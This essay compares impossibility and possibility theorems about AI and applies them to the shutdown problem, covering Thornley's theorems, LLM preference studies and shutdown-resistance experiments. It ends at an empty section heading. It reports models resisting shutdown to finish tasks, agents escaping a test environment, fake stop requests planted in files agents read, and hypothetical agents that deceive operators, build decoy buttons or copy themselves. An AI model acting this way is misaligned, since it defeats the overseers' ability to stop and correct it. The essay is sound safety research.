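# Impossibility and possibility theorems about AI: which kind tells us more about trained systems

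## What the two kinds of theorem say and when they apply to a trained system

An impossibility result about artificial intelligence (AI) is a theorem that no system satisfying certain assumptions has a given property. A possibility result is a theorem that at least one system satisfying certain assumptions has the property, and it is usually proved by constructing such a system on paper. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists several dozen negative results of interest to AI researchers, from Gödel's incompleteness theorems to claims about the limits of explaining an AI system's decisions, and marks a fair number of them as not yet proved. There are results of both kinds about the shutdown problem, which is the problem of designing an agent that does useful work and still lets people switch it off.

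Anyone with the training can check line by line whether such a proof's conclusion follows from its assumptions, but this does not settle whether the theorem describes any system that somebody will build. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, name four things that a machine-checked proof of a program's safety depends on but cannot establish: that the checking software is sound, that the underlying mathematical theory is consistent, that the formal definition of safety captures what people mean by safety, and that the program in the proof matches the one in deployment. Their example of a mismatch is the test environment that OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. A proof about the environment as its testers had modelled it would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

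Disputes about AI theorems are usually about the definitions, the match with reality, and whether training would ever produce the system that the theorem describes. Kang and Kim can leave aside the question about training because their program already exists. The disputes are seldom about the proof-checking software or the consistency of arithmetic.

### The two logical forms

Let $x$ stand for a system and $P(x)$ for the statement that $x$ has the property in question. An impossibility result has the form

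$$\forall x \in A:\ \neg P(x)$$

or in words: for every system in class $A$, property $P$ fails. A possibility result has the form

$$\exists x \in B:\ P(x)$$

or: there is a system in class $B$ for which $P$ holds. The assumptions of each theorem define its class.

If $A$ and $B$ are the same class, the two statements contradict each other and at most one of them is true. If both are true, the system that has $P$ must lie outside $A$, so it breaks at least one assumption of the impossibility theorem. An impossibility theorem is therefore useful to someone looking for a possibility theorem. Thornley (2024), *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting a list of innocuous-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of their own shutdown button. He then proposes asking, for each condition, whether it is feasible to train a useful agent that violates it and whether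 the violation would help to keep the agent shutdownable. On a cursory look, he finds no condition for which both answers are clearly yes. Thornley (2025), *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, later proposes giving up the completeness (defined below) of the agent's preferences.

A single example is enough to prove an existential statement, whereas a universal one needs an argument that covers every case. In safety work, existential statements often need such an argument too, because the property $P$ is often universal itself. For example, "this program never escapes its sandbox" is a claim about every input and every number of steps. A possibility result about such a property has the form "there is a system such that, for every input, nothing bad happens", so anyone who presents an example system must also prove that it is safe on every input. Kang and Kim explain that the usual way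 to do this is to find an invariant, which is a feature of the program's state that holds at the start, still holds after each step and rules out a violation.

Neither form of theorem specifies how common the relevant systems are. A statement about "every system in $A$" can be true whether $A$ contains nearly all the systems anyone would build or none of them. "There is a system in $B$" is true even if only one in a trillion qualifies.

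### What training produces

A trained system is the particular system that a learning procedure outputs. Developers choose an architecture, which for a neural network is a fixed pattern of arithmetic containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They also choose data for it to learn from, or an environment and a reward, which is a numerical score for what the system does. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters. It is usually a version of gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a tiny change to each parameter would alter the error on the data, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. A random seed fixes the parameters' starting values and the order of the data, so the same procedure outputs a different network if the seed changes.

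Training an agent produces a policy, a rule $\pi(a \mid s)$ that gives the probability of each action $a$ in each situation $s$. An optimal policy earns the highest expected reward. Theorists like to study optimal policies because optimality is easy to reason about. Training aims at high reward but may stop short of the optimum, so a theorem about optimal policies applies to a trained policy only to the extent that training got close to the optimum in the respects that matter.

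The training recipe, rather than the theorist, determines which system we get from a very large set of possible networks. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) studied Pythia 31M, a very small language model by current standards. They estimated that parameters drawn at random from its starting distribution would have about a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of giving a network that behaves almost exactly like the trained one. The estimator tends to underestimate this probability, but a trained network is still clearly a very unusual member of the set its architecture allows. A property that holds for some networks in that set, or even most of them, may therefore not hold for the trained one.

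### How the theorems describe an agent

The shutdown theorems describe an agent by its preferences over what might happen, without reference to its parameters. Their vocabulary comes from decision theory. A trajectory is a full course of states and actions up to shutdown. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. For example, a lottery over trajectories might give a 90% chance of delivering a parcel and shutting down at noon, and a 10% chance of dropping it and shutting down at nine. In Thornley's framework, the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs, which need not be accurate.

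He starts from weak preference, written $X \succeq Y$ and read roughly as "the agent ranks $X$ at least as high as $Y$". The other relations follow from it:

- The agent strictly prefers $X$ to $Y$ if $X \succeq Y$ and not $Y \succeq X$.
- It is indifferent if $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq X$.
- It has a preferential gap if neither holds.

An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two options $X$ and $Y$, at least one of $X \succeq Y$ and $Y \succeq X$ is true. If neither is true, the agent has a gap between the options. An agent with a gap prefers neither option, as does an indifferent agent, but improving one of the options can reveal the difference. An agent that is indifferent between two delivery routes will strictly prefer either one once a small bonus is added to it, while an agent with a gap between the routes may still have no preference.

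It is not obvious what "ranks" means for a trained network. Thornley's later paper avoids this problem by defining preferences in terms of behaviour. An agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ if it would choose $X$ every time, and lacks a preference if its choice between them varies by chance. Under this definition, an assumption such as completeness is a claim about choices, so an experimenter can test it on a trained agent without deciding whether the agent wants anything.

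### The conditions for transfer

A theorem transfers to a trained system when its conclusion is true of that system, exactly or nearly. For both kinds of theorem, it matters how well the system fits the assumptions and how closely the formal property matches the one we want. For possibility theorems only, it also matters whether training can reach a system of the kind shown to be possible.

Assumption fit means that the trained system and its setting satisfy the theorem's assumptions. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) points out that the guarantees of formal methods hold in an ideal model and are only as good as that model. For an impossibility result, the trained system only has to belong to class $A$. This can be hard to establish, partly because authors do not always state their assumptions. Brcic and Yampolskiy found that some theorems in their survey were too specific, or rested on implicit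 assumptions that limited their application. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that the formal arguments about shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence before they support fears of catastrophe.

Possibility results have assumptions too. In *Differentiable Horn Programs*, an example from outside safety, Mejri (2026) designs a neural-style operator that reasons with if-then rules. He proves that for every finite set of such rules there is an explicit setting of the parameters with which the operator, applied repeatedly, derives exactly the facts that follow from the rules. The guarantee holds only within a window of steps, because each step leaks a very small amount of activation into facts that do not follow, and the leak eventually pushes them over the threshold as well. For sparse rule sets the window is more than 360,000 steps, and in Mejri's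 tests the operator needed at most 32, so the assumption that it stops within the window restricts it very little here.

Reachability means that a feasible training procedure outputs a system of the kind that the theorem shows to exist. An impossibility result does not require reachability, because it covers every member of $A$, including whichever one training produces. A possibility result covers only the constructed system. Mejri's constructed parameters gave perfect accuracy on 2,000 test cases, but he states that gradient descent is not guaranteed to find them. *Constructive Bounds for the Topological Expressivity of Neural Networks* (2026) likewise cautions that its theorem establishes that a suitable network exists, not that gradient descent can consistently reach it. *Mind The Gap* (2025) reports that ordinary training does miss such constructed solutions, even on relatively simple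 problems.

Whether a theorem applies to a trained system also depends on how its formal property $P$ relates to $W$, the property people care about. An impossibility result carries over if anything with $W$ would also have $P$, since ruling out $P$ then rules out $W$, while a possibility result carries over if anything with $P$ would also have $W$. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that one family of impossibility theorems, those about the limits of deduction, rules out 100% guarantees of security. An operator who would settle for a very low rate of failure wants something weaker, which those theorems do not rule out.

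A possibility result can fail on every one of these conditions at once. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a 2016 construction by Martin and colleagues in which an agent receives a negative reward everywhere except in the shutdown state, where the reward is zero. If the agent knows its environment and acts optimally, it goes to the shutdown state as directly as it can, so it does not resist being switched off. But an agent in the open world does not fully know its environment, as the result assumes it does, and training in so large an environment is not guaranteed to produce an optimal policy. The agent is also useless, because it shuts itself down instead of doing its job. Thornley argues that this matters for safety as well as for profit, because if researchers can offer only shutdownable agents that are not useful, some developers may choose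 to build useful agents that are not shutdownable.

### A thousand controllers

Suppose a team wants to train a controller for a warehouse robot, and its architecture allows exactly 1,000 different controllers. A controller succeeds if the robot moves the parcels and also stops whenever somebody presses the stop button. 900 of the controllers have some feature $C$. One mathematician proves that every controller with $C$ fails. Another constructs controller number 417 and proves that it succeeds, so at least one controller does. Number 417 must then be among the 100 that lack $C$.

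If a training procedure picks one of the 1,000 controllers uniformly at random, the impossibility theorem implies that its chance of success is at most 10%, because at least 900 controllers fail. The possibility theorem implies that the chance is at least 0.1%, because at least one controller succeeds. Neither theorem determines where the chance falls between those limits. The upper limit also depends on the number of controllers that have $C$, which is not part of the theorem. If only ten had $C$, instead of 900, the same theorem would give an upper limit of 99%.

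Real training does not pick uniformly. Let $q$ be the probability with which a given procedure returns a controller, or a member of a group of controllers. Then

$$q(417)\ \le\ \Pr(\text{success})\ \le\ 1 - q(C).$$

The right-hand side is the same bound that Thornley draws from his own theorems. We can be no more confident that an agent will leave its shutdown button alone than we are that it violates at least one of the conditions. This bound varies greatly between procedures.

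| Training procedure | Returns a controller with $C$ | Returns number 417 | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draw | 90% | 0.1% | 0.1% to 10% |
| Biased towards $C$ | 99.9% | never | 0% to 0.1% |
| Biased away from $C$ | 5% | never | 0% to 95% |
| Biased towards number 417 | 5% | 80% | 80% to 95% |

Both theorems are true in every row. The rows differ in $q$, a fact about training that neither mathematician has proved anything about. Counting systems gives a probability only if every system is equally likely to be drawn, which is easy to assume without noticing. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) raises a similar objection to well-known theorems by Turner and colleagues, arguing that what happens under most rearrangements of an agent's value function reveals little about how the agent will actually behave.

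Researchers are still studying how the draw is biased in real networks. Scherlis and Belrose favour the volume hypothesis, which holds that simple functions take up more of an architecture's parameter space, and that which low-error network the optimiser reaches is affected by how much space each kind takes up. In the strongest version, training is an exact sample in which each network is weighted by its prior probability and its fit to the data. They think this version is likely false for real networks, and endorse a weaker one in which the proportions hold between whole regions of parameter space but not within them. In either version, gradient descent is far from a uniform draw over everything the architecture can express.

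After training, the team has one controller and can inspect it. If it has $C$, it fails, even if that outcome was unlikely beforehand. If it is number 417, it succeeds. If it is one of the other 99 controllers without $C$, neither theorem applies and the team has to test it.

### What a failed transfer leaves open

Suppose the inspection shows that the controller lacks $C$. The impossibility theorem then no longer applies, which is some good news, but the controller may still fail for another reason. Under the uniform draw, its chance of success now lies between 1% (if number 417 is the only good controller among the 100) and 100% (if all of them are good).

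Kang and Kim give the example of Turing's undecidability theorem, which implies, under mild conditions, that no procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. The theorem concerns idealised machines with unbounded memory. A real computer has only $n$ bits, and therefore at most $2^n$ states, which someone could in principle check one by one, so the theorem does not strictly apply to any existing computer. But $n$ runs into the billions and nobody can carry out the check, so the defender of a real system faces much the same problem.

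An unreachable construction also does not show that training cannot produce a system with the desired property. If training never returns number 417, one of the other 99 controllers without $C$ may still succeed, and a different reward or architecture might lead to number 417. A similar change has already happened in neural network theory. As *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks* (2019) recounts, researchers had shown that finding parameters that fit a given dataset perfectly is NP-hard in some cases, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Later proofs showed that gradient descent finds such parameters when the network is much larger than the dataset. Those proofs concern only a perfect fit to the training data, which is much easier to score than a willingness to be switched off.

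## The shutdown theorems and the premises that trained systems may break

Soares and colleagues posed the shutdown problem in 2015 as part of a wider aim they called corrigibility. In Thorstad's summary, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. Thornley works with a narrower version of the problem. He asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses its shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

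Some systems are easy to shut down. Thornley's example is MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which does not know that people could switch it off and could not stop them anyway. Shutdown becomes difficult when an agent has a goal and understands what a shutdown button does. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* informally describes an AI that is optimising for some goal and realises that its future self will drop the goal if anyone presses the button. Its present goal is therefore better served if nobody presses it.

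Soares and colleagues proved that agents that maximise expected utility (the probability-weighted average of how much the agent values each outcome) often have an incentive to prevent or cause the pressing of their shutdown button. Thornley's theorems cover a wider class of agents and give conditions under which those agents act on the incentive.

### The choice between Prevent, Leave and Cause

The first theorem is about a "shutdown-influencing state", in which the agent has three actions:

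- Leave: the agent does not touch the button, and the probability that someone presses it is $g$.
- Prevent: the agent tries to stop people pressing the button, which lowers the probability to $f$.
- Cause: the agent tries to bring the pressing about, which raises the probability to $h$. Thorstad calls this action Press.

If someone presses the button, the agent shuts down at once. Otherwise it carries on. The three actions change only how likely a press is, so in this setting choosing Prevent makes neither outcome worse for the agent. Let $P$ be the lottery the agent expects if someone presses the button, and $U$ the lottery it expects if nobody does.

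The theorem has six premises:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on which other lotteries are on offer.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts which lottery it would end up with after each action, and evaluates the action by that prediction. It needs to think only one step ahead.
- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause. It may care a great deal whether someone presses the button, but it does not care whether it tried to interfere.
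- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects, it does not mind probability moving from one to the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent ranks $X$ at least as high as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as high as $Z$, it ranks $X$ at least as high as $Z$.
- Better Chances: the agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ exactly when it prefers a larger chance of getting $X$ rather than $Y$ to a smaller one.

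Thornley also assumes throughout that an agent never chooses an action when it prefers another available one. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers $U$ to $P$ will reliably choose Prevent, and an agent that prefers $P$ to $U$ will reliably choose Cause. The theorem does not cover an agent that prefers neither. Completeness first appears as a premise in the second theorem.

To see how the proof works, take a delivery robot that expects to deliver ten more parcels if it keeps running and none if it shuts down. It thinks the chance that someone will press the button is 50% if it chooses Leave, 10% if it chooses Prevent and 90% if it chooses Cause.

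1. By Backward Induction, the robot takes Prevent to give the lottery $0.1P_{\text{Prevent}} + 0.9U_{\text{Prevent}}$ and Leave to give $0.5P_{\text{Leave}} + 0.5U_{\text{Leave}}$.
2. $P_{\text{Prevent}}$ and $P_{\text{Leave}}$ differ only in what the robot tried to do to the button, and so do $U_{\text{Prevent}}$ and $U_{\text{Leave}}$. By the two indifference premises, the robot is therefore indifferent between $0.1P_{\text{Prevent}} + 0.9U_{\text{Prevent}}$ and $0.1P_{\text{Leave}} + 0.9U_{\text{Leave}}$.
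3. The robot prefers $U_{\text{Leave}}$ to $P_{\text{Leave}}$. By Better Chances, it prefers $0.1P_{\text{Leave}} + 0.9U_{\text{Leave}}$ to $0.5P_{\text{Leave}} + 0.5U_{\text{Leave}}$.
4. By Transitivity, it prefers Prevent to Leave. The same steps show that it prefers Prevent to Cause.

Prevent is worth 9 expected parcels, Leave 5 and Cause 1. But the proof doesn't use these expected values, so it also covers agents that do not maximise the expected value of anything. The robot would choose Prevent every time, however little that lowered the chance of the button being pressed, even if only from 50% to 49%.

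### How usefulness leads to a preference about the button

The second theorem suggests that it is hard to build a useful agent that prefers neither $U$ nor $P$. It assumes Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Under these assumptions, if the agent lacks a preference between $X$ and $Y$, then anything it prefers to $X$ it also prefers to $Y$, and anything it ranks below $X$ it also ranks below $Y$. In the proof, Completeness rules out preferential gaps, so the lack of preference must be indifference, and by Transitivity anything preferred to one of two equally ranked options is also preferred to the other.

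Thornley illustrates this with an agent whose job is to discover facts. It can discover 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 facts before either an early or a later shutdown, which gives six short trajectories and six long ones. A useful agent prefers more facts to fewer when the lengths are the same. If it lacks a preference between the short and long trajectories with 3 facts, it must therefore prefer the long trajectory with 4 facts to the short one with 3. Each short trajectory can tie with at most one long trajectory, and vice versa, so the agent lacks a preference in at most 6 of the 36 short–long pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a preference about when it shuts down, and by the first theorem, such preferences lead it to try to manipulate the button. The argument fails without Completeness, which is why Thornley later proposed giving up that premise.

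In the real world, interfering with a button takes time and resources, and this might be enough to put an agent off. The third theorem is about how much an agent will pay. Thornley writes a trajectory as a list of numbers that give how far the agent achieves its goals at each step, ending in "shutdown" if someone presses the button. An agent is patient, in a given case, if it will give up an amount $e$ early to gain $ke$ later, and would refuse a gain of $e$ early that cost it $le$ later:

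$$\langle \mathbf{a}, i-e, \mathbf{b}, j+ke, \mathbf{c}\rangle \succ \langle \mathbf{a}, i, \mathbf{b}, j, \mathbf{c}\rangle \succ \langle \mathbf{a}, i+e, \mathbf{b}, j-le, \mathbf{c}\rangle$$

The bold letters stand for whatever happens at the other steps. The theorem keeps the second theorem's three premises and adds Pareto Indifference, which requires the agent to be indifferent between trajectories with the same numbers and the same time of shutdown. It concludes that at least one of the following holds:

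$$\langle \mathbf{a}, i-e, \mathbf{b}, j+ke, \mathbf{c}\rangle \succ \langle \mathbf{a}, i, \mathbf{b}, \text{shutdown}\rangle$$

$$\langle \mathbf{a}, i, \mathbf{b}, \text{shutdown}\rangle \succ \langle \mathbf{a}, i+e, \mathbf{b}, j-le, \mathbf{c}\rangle$$

In the first case the agent will give up $e$ to avoid a shutdown, and in the second it will give up $e$ to bring one about. The proof compares $\langle \mathbf{a}, i, \mathbf{b}, j, \mathbf{c}\rangle$ with the trajectory that ends after $\mathbf{b}$. By Completeness, the agent prefers the first trajectory, prefers the second, or is indifferent between them. Transitivity then gives the first case, the second, or both.

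In Thornley's numerical example, a fact-discovering agent would rather find 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which requires little patience. If a step with no facts makes no difference to it, it would also rather find nothing at the first step and 101 facts at the second than find 50 at the first and then shut down. It will therefore put everything it could have used to find those 50 facts into keeping the button unpressed.

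More patient agents will sacrifice more to manipulate the shutdown button. Suppose an agent values a fact discovered at the next step half as much as one discovered now. It will give up at most 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next step. An agent that values the later facts at 90% will give up as many as 90. If manipulating the button takes 60 facts' worth of effort, only the second agent will do it. But the first agent would also be a poor researcher, because it would refuse to spend the same effort on an experiment that would yield 101 facts a step later. Thornley thinks training agents to be impatient is promising, although whether it would be enough depends on whether people can ensure that manipulating the button takes more effort than the agent is willing to spend.

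### Whether language models satisfy the premises

Developers build most of today's general-purpose agents on large language models (LLMs), so the theorems matter in practice only if an LLM's behaviour fits the premises at least roughly. The assumption that an agent never takes a dispreferred action does not hold exactly. An LLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and usually draws each token at random. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) points out that when a model must state its choice in a single token, its selection rule is exactly the conditional logit model, which economists have used since the 1970s. Under that rule, better options get higher probabilities, but no option has zero probability. A model's choices can still be arbitrarily close to reliable, so the theorem's conclusion may still nearly hold.

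A more serious problem is that the preferences an LLM reports may not govern what it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven LLMs to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. They fitted a ranking to each model's choices, and the rankings predicted 94% of further choices on average. They then gave the models writing tasks and told them that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won a competition. A panel of other LLMs compared pairs of entries without knowing which outcome was at stake. The entry written for the outcome the model ranked high won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. When Zhou and Ackerman instead urged the models to try hard, the entries won 76.8% of comparisons against entries written without the urging, so the models were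 capable of better work.

This is only weak evidence that LLMs lack preferences in the behavioural sense that Thornley later adopts, since writing a better essay differs from choosing one action over another, and the models may not have believed in the sponsor. But it does mean that a model's consistent answers to a questionnaire are poor evidence that the theorems' premises hold when the same model runs as an agent.

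Most of the direct evidence on Transitivity comes from questionnaires of this kind. *Utility Engineering* (2025) collected pairwise choices from 23 LLMs and found that preference cycles, in which a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, made up less than 1% of cases in the largest models. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) disputes the broader claim that these models have coherent values. It varied the statements systematically, in 100 "ladders", to test whether a model's preferences carried over to new cases. It found less coherence than the earlier work had, and coherence appeared to depend more on whether the model reasoned before answering than on its size.

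Even by the pessimistic figures, trained systems' preferences are mostly transitive. A few cycles elsewhere would not affect the proof, which needs Transitivity only for the few lotteries that Prevent, Leave and Cause lead to. Thornley also finds it hard to see how violating Transitivity could keep an agent shutdownable. An agent with cyclical preferences about the button might choose any of the three actions.

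The same questionnaires are less informative about Completeness. A model with a preferential gap between two options still has to pick one if an experimenter forces it to choose, so its answers may look like those of an indifferent model. Adding a small bonus to one option, as with the delivery routes, would tell the two apart. A failure of Completeness would help more with shutdown than a failure of any other premise, provided the gaps were between trajectories of different lengths. A gap between two unrelated political policies, for example, would not help.

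Better Chances probably holds in models that reason before they answer. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested several families of LLMs on four standard axioms of rational choice, including Completeness and Transitivity. Compliance was consistently higher when models reasoned first, and models that skipped this step often broke even basic requirements. One small reasoning model, Qwen-3-4B, switched sharply between a sure sum and a gamble at the point where the gamble became worth more on average, and it took stated probabilities almost at face value. A model that handles probabilities this well would presumably prefer a larger chance of something it wants. The second indifference premise is also about handling probabilities sensibly, and an agent that violated either premise would be erratic rather than safe. One could test the second premise by moving probability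 between two outcomes that the model treats as equal.

Tak and colleagues also found that the same model refused nearly every gamble when prompted to feel fear. The theorems describe an agent with one set of preferences, but an LLM's preferences can change with its instructions. One trained model may therefore count as many agents for Thornley's purposes, and test results under one prompt might not hold under another.

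Prompts also make Option Set Independence doubtful. In the conditional logit model, adding a third option leaves the relative odds of the first two unchanged, provided that their scores stay the same. But an LLM computes its scores from the whole prompt, which includes the third option. One could test the premise by presenting the same two options with and without a third. The nearest finding in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* is that being coherent about economic matters such as risk and return is separate from being unaffected by economically irrelevant features. Stuart Armstrong's 2015 proposal for the shutdown problem breaks this premise on purpose, by adding a correcting term to the agent's utility function so that the agent is always indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues found several ways in which such agents still fail to be shutdownable.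 An LLM that breaks the premise by accident, for example because a third option changes its scores for the first two, would not have even the partial protection that the correcting term gives.

Any agent worth deploying will satisfy Backward Induction and the patience condition to some degree. An agent that violated Backward Induction would not think even one step ahead. Patience requires only that an agent give up progress now for more progress later, as a coding agent does when it reads twenty files before editing one. Experimenters could measure Backward Induction by asking a model what it would do after each available action, and patience by varying how long the model has to wait for a result. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation is the premise most likely to fail in an LLM, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

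### What changes when someone asks the agent to shut down

Thorstad accepts the other five premises for the sake of argument and attacks how people use the theorem. His example is his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating it and a conditional preference for dropping it if asked. In Thornley's setting, nobody asks the agent anything. Thorstad adds an earlier step at which a person may request a shutdown, and argues that the request makes a difference in two ways.

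First, it changes the agent's beliefs. If people who can see the agent's work want it to stop, that is evidence that continuing would be harmful. Suppose the delivery robot hears an urgent request and concludes that there is a 5% chance that continuing will do damage as bad, in its view, as losing 1,000 parcels. Continuing is now worth $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 1000 = -40.5$ parcels, while shutting down is still worth nothing. Every premise of the theorem may still hold, but the robot now prefers $P$ to $U$, so by the theorem it will choose Cause. Thornley counts this as a failure too, but Thorstad sees nothing wrong with an agent encouraging its own shutdown when its actions would lead to a catastrophe. The off-switch game, a model in which a robot learns what a person wants from the person's decision to switch it off, relies on the same kind of updating.

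Second, a request changes the agent's options, because choosing Prevent now means defying the person who made it. An agent that cares about respecting human wishes will not be indifferent between a trajectory in which it defied a request and an otherwise identical one in which it complied. Such an agent violates Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the theorem no longer applies.

Thornley had anticipated an agent with an aversion to manipulating the button, and argued that nobody could be confident that training had made this aversion general enough. Suppose trainers give an agent less reward whenever it blocks a person's way to the button, until it stops doing so. A capable agent could still hide behaviour that people would dislike, talk them out of pressing the button with misleading arguments, build a decoy button, or make copies of itself that ignore the real one. The trainers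 could penalise each of these too, but the agent might learn a list of forbidden methods instead of a general aversion, because no simple formula determines what counts as manipulating the button.

The aversion might also be too weak. Suppose the delivery robot, with no request, treats an attempt at Prevent as a loss of $c$ parcels. Prevent is then worth $9 - c$ and Leave 5, so any $c$ above 4 keeps the robot away from the button. If the robot later finds an opportunity to deliver 1,000 parcels, Prevent is worth $900 - c$ and Leave 500, so $c$ has to exceed 400. An aversion that was strong enough throughout training could fail the first time the stakes were much higher.

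Thorstad replies that developers need to train this particular aversion only if the agent is already disposed to cause catastrophes and ignore requests to stop. He argues that an agent can often fail to do what people want without being that bad, just as his dog often disobeys him but will not eat him. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the theorem alone as evidence of coming catastrophe. It is less helpful to an engineer who needs to know whether a particular agent will stop, because training also has to instil respect for human wishes, and that respect could also turn out to be narrow or weak.

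An experiment could test the disputed premise directly by offering the agent a small bonus for trying to prevent the button press in a situation where trying has no effect on whether the press happens, so that $f = g$. An agent that is indifferent to manipulation will take the bonus, while an averse one will refuse it. The size of the bonus needed to get an averse agent to try would measure how strong its aversion is, at least in that situation. Repeating the test with different methods of manipulation would give some evidence of how general the aversion is.

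### Experiments on shutdown resistance

Experiments so far have mostly measured whether models resist shutdown. In the study that Thorstad considers the most comprehensive, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a series of maths problems, which the models fetched one at a time with a command. Partway through, they told each model that its next use of the command would run a script to shut it down. They counted the model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, o3 and GPT-5 from OpenAI and Grok 4 from xAI, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

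Resistance to shutdown depended heavily on the instructions. When the user's prompt told models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the prompt added that models should comply even if this interfered with their task, and to 2% when it said that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. In a reanalysis that Thorstad also describes, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, told three leading models exactly how to let themselves be shut down, by continuing to call the command, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system would replace them, although one would expect an agent that valued its own survival to resist on hearing this.

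The study comes close to testing the first theorem's conclusion, because the models had a chance to interfere with a shutdown that had not yet happened. Thorstad himself thinks the theorem may describe the models in the original condition well. Shutting down would have left their task unfinished, and nobody had asked them to put the shutdown first. But the study does not test the premises, and the effect of the instructions has more than one explanation. The models may have come to prefer shutting down, in which case all the premises could still hold, or they may have become averse to interfering, in which case one premise fails. A model that preferred shutting down should have taken any opportunity to bring the shutdown forward, while one that was averse to interfering would have let it happen.

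The most recent large experiment tested whether agents obey a shutdown request that has already reached them. In *ShutdownMod*, a project on which Thornley also worked, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted a request to stop into recordings of agents at work and observed how a model responded. The recordings covered 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair real software; Terminal-Bench 2, in which they work at a command line; and SWE-chat, which contains conversations between developers and coding agents. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at ten points in every recording, giving 63,000 trials. The models could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for the request's digital signature to be checked to find out whether it came from their trusted operator.

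On average, the models resisted in only 0.8% of the SWE-bench trials, 1.4% of those based on developers' conversations and 3.6% of those at the command line. In a second set of runs, the same requests arrived as plain text without the signature system, and resistance was often much higher. In a third set, Biyani and colleagues hid fake requests in the files and data that the agent was reading, so stopping was a mistake. The results on Terminal-Bench 2 were as follows.

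| Model | Resisted, with signature check | Resisted, without it | Stopped for a fake request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

These figures support part of Thorstad's argument. A request is evidence about what people want only if it comes from the right people, and some models seem to treat a doubtful sender as a reason to continue. On Terminal-Bench 2, 38.6% of the responses that resisted described the request as suspicious. But doubts about authority did not explain all the resistance, since 60.8% of the resisting responses on SWE-chat came after the model had confirmed that the signature was genuine. The models often explained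 that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. After a warning that it had used 95% of its token budget and an order to stop, Kimi wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This explanation looks at least one step ahead, as Backward Induction requires, but it does not prove what caused the behaviour.

In the runs with a signature check, models on all three collections resisted least when they read in the request that the team had cancelled the task. We would expect this if they resist in order to finish their work, since a cancelled task gives them less reason to prefer $U$ to $P$. This is indirect evidence about the preference that the first theorem starts from, but it does not show whether the six premises hold.

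The percentages also don't show how firm a model's preferences are. Without the signature check, Qwen resisted in 47.5% of trials, with only one response per combination of task and request. A model that always resisted in about half of those situations and never in the others would get roughly that score, and so would a model that chose at random every time. On Thornley's behavioural definition, the first model has a preference in each situation and the second has none. Experimenters would have to repeat each situation many times to tell them apart.

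ShutdownMod tests whether an agent shuts down when told to, which is the first of Thornley's three requirements. His theorems are about the second, that the agent leave the button alone beforehand. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to shut down would score as perfectly compliant. They tested only goals given to the models in the prompt, and an agent that acquired a harmful goal in training might resist more. They suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where the agent could tamper with it. This would test the theorem's conclusion. Adding a small bonus for tampering that had no effect would also test the disputed premise.

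## Other impossibility theorems and what happens when assumptions hold only roughly

Large language models' preferences are mostly transitive and their choices are mostly reliable. Strictly, a proof that assumes perfect transitivity or perfect reliability implies nothing about such a system. We need an approximate version of the theorem, which limits how far the conclusion can fail when a system violates the assumptions by a known amount. Some impossibility theorems have an approximate version, while others stop applying at the smallest violation. A theorem can also hold approximately when one assumption is violated but not when another is.

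### Arrow's theorem with occasional cycles

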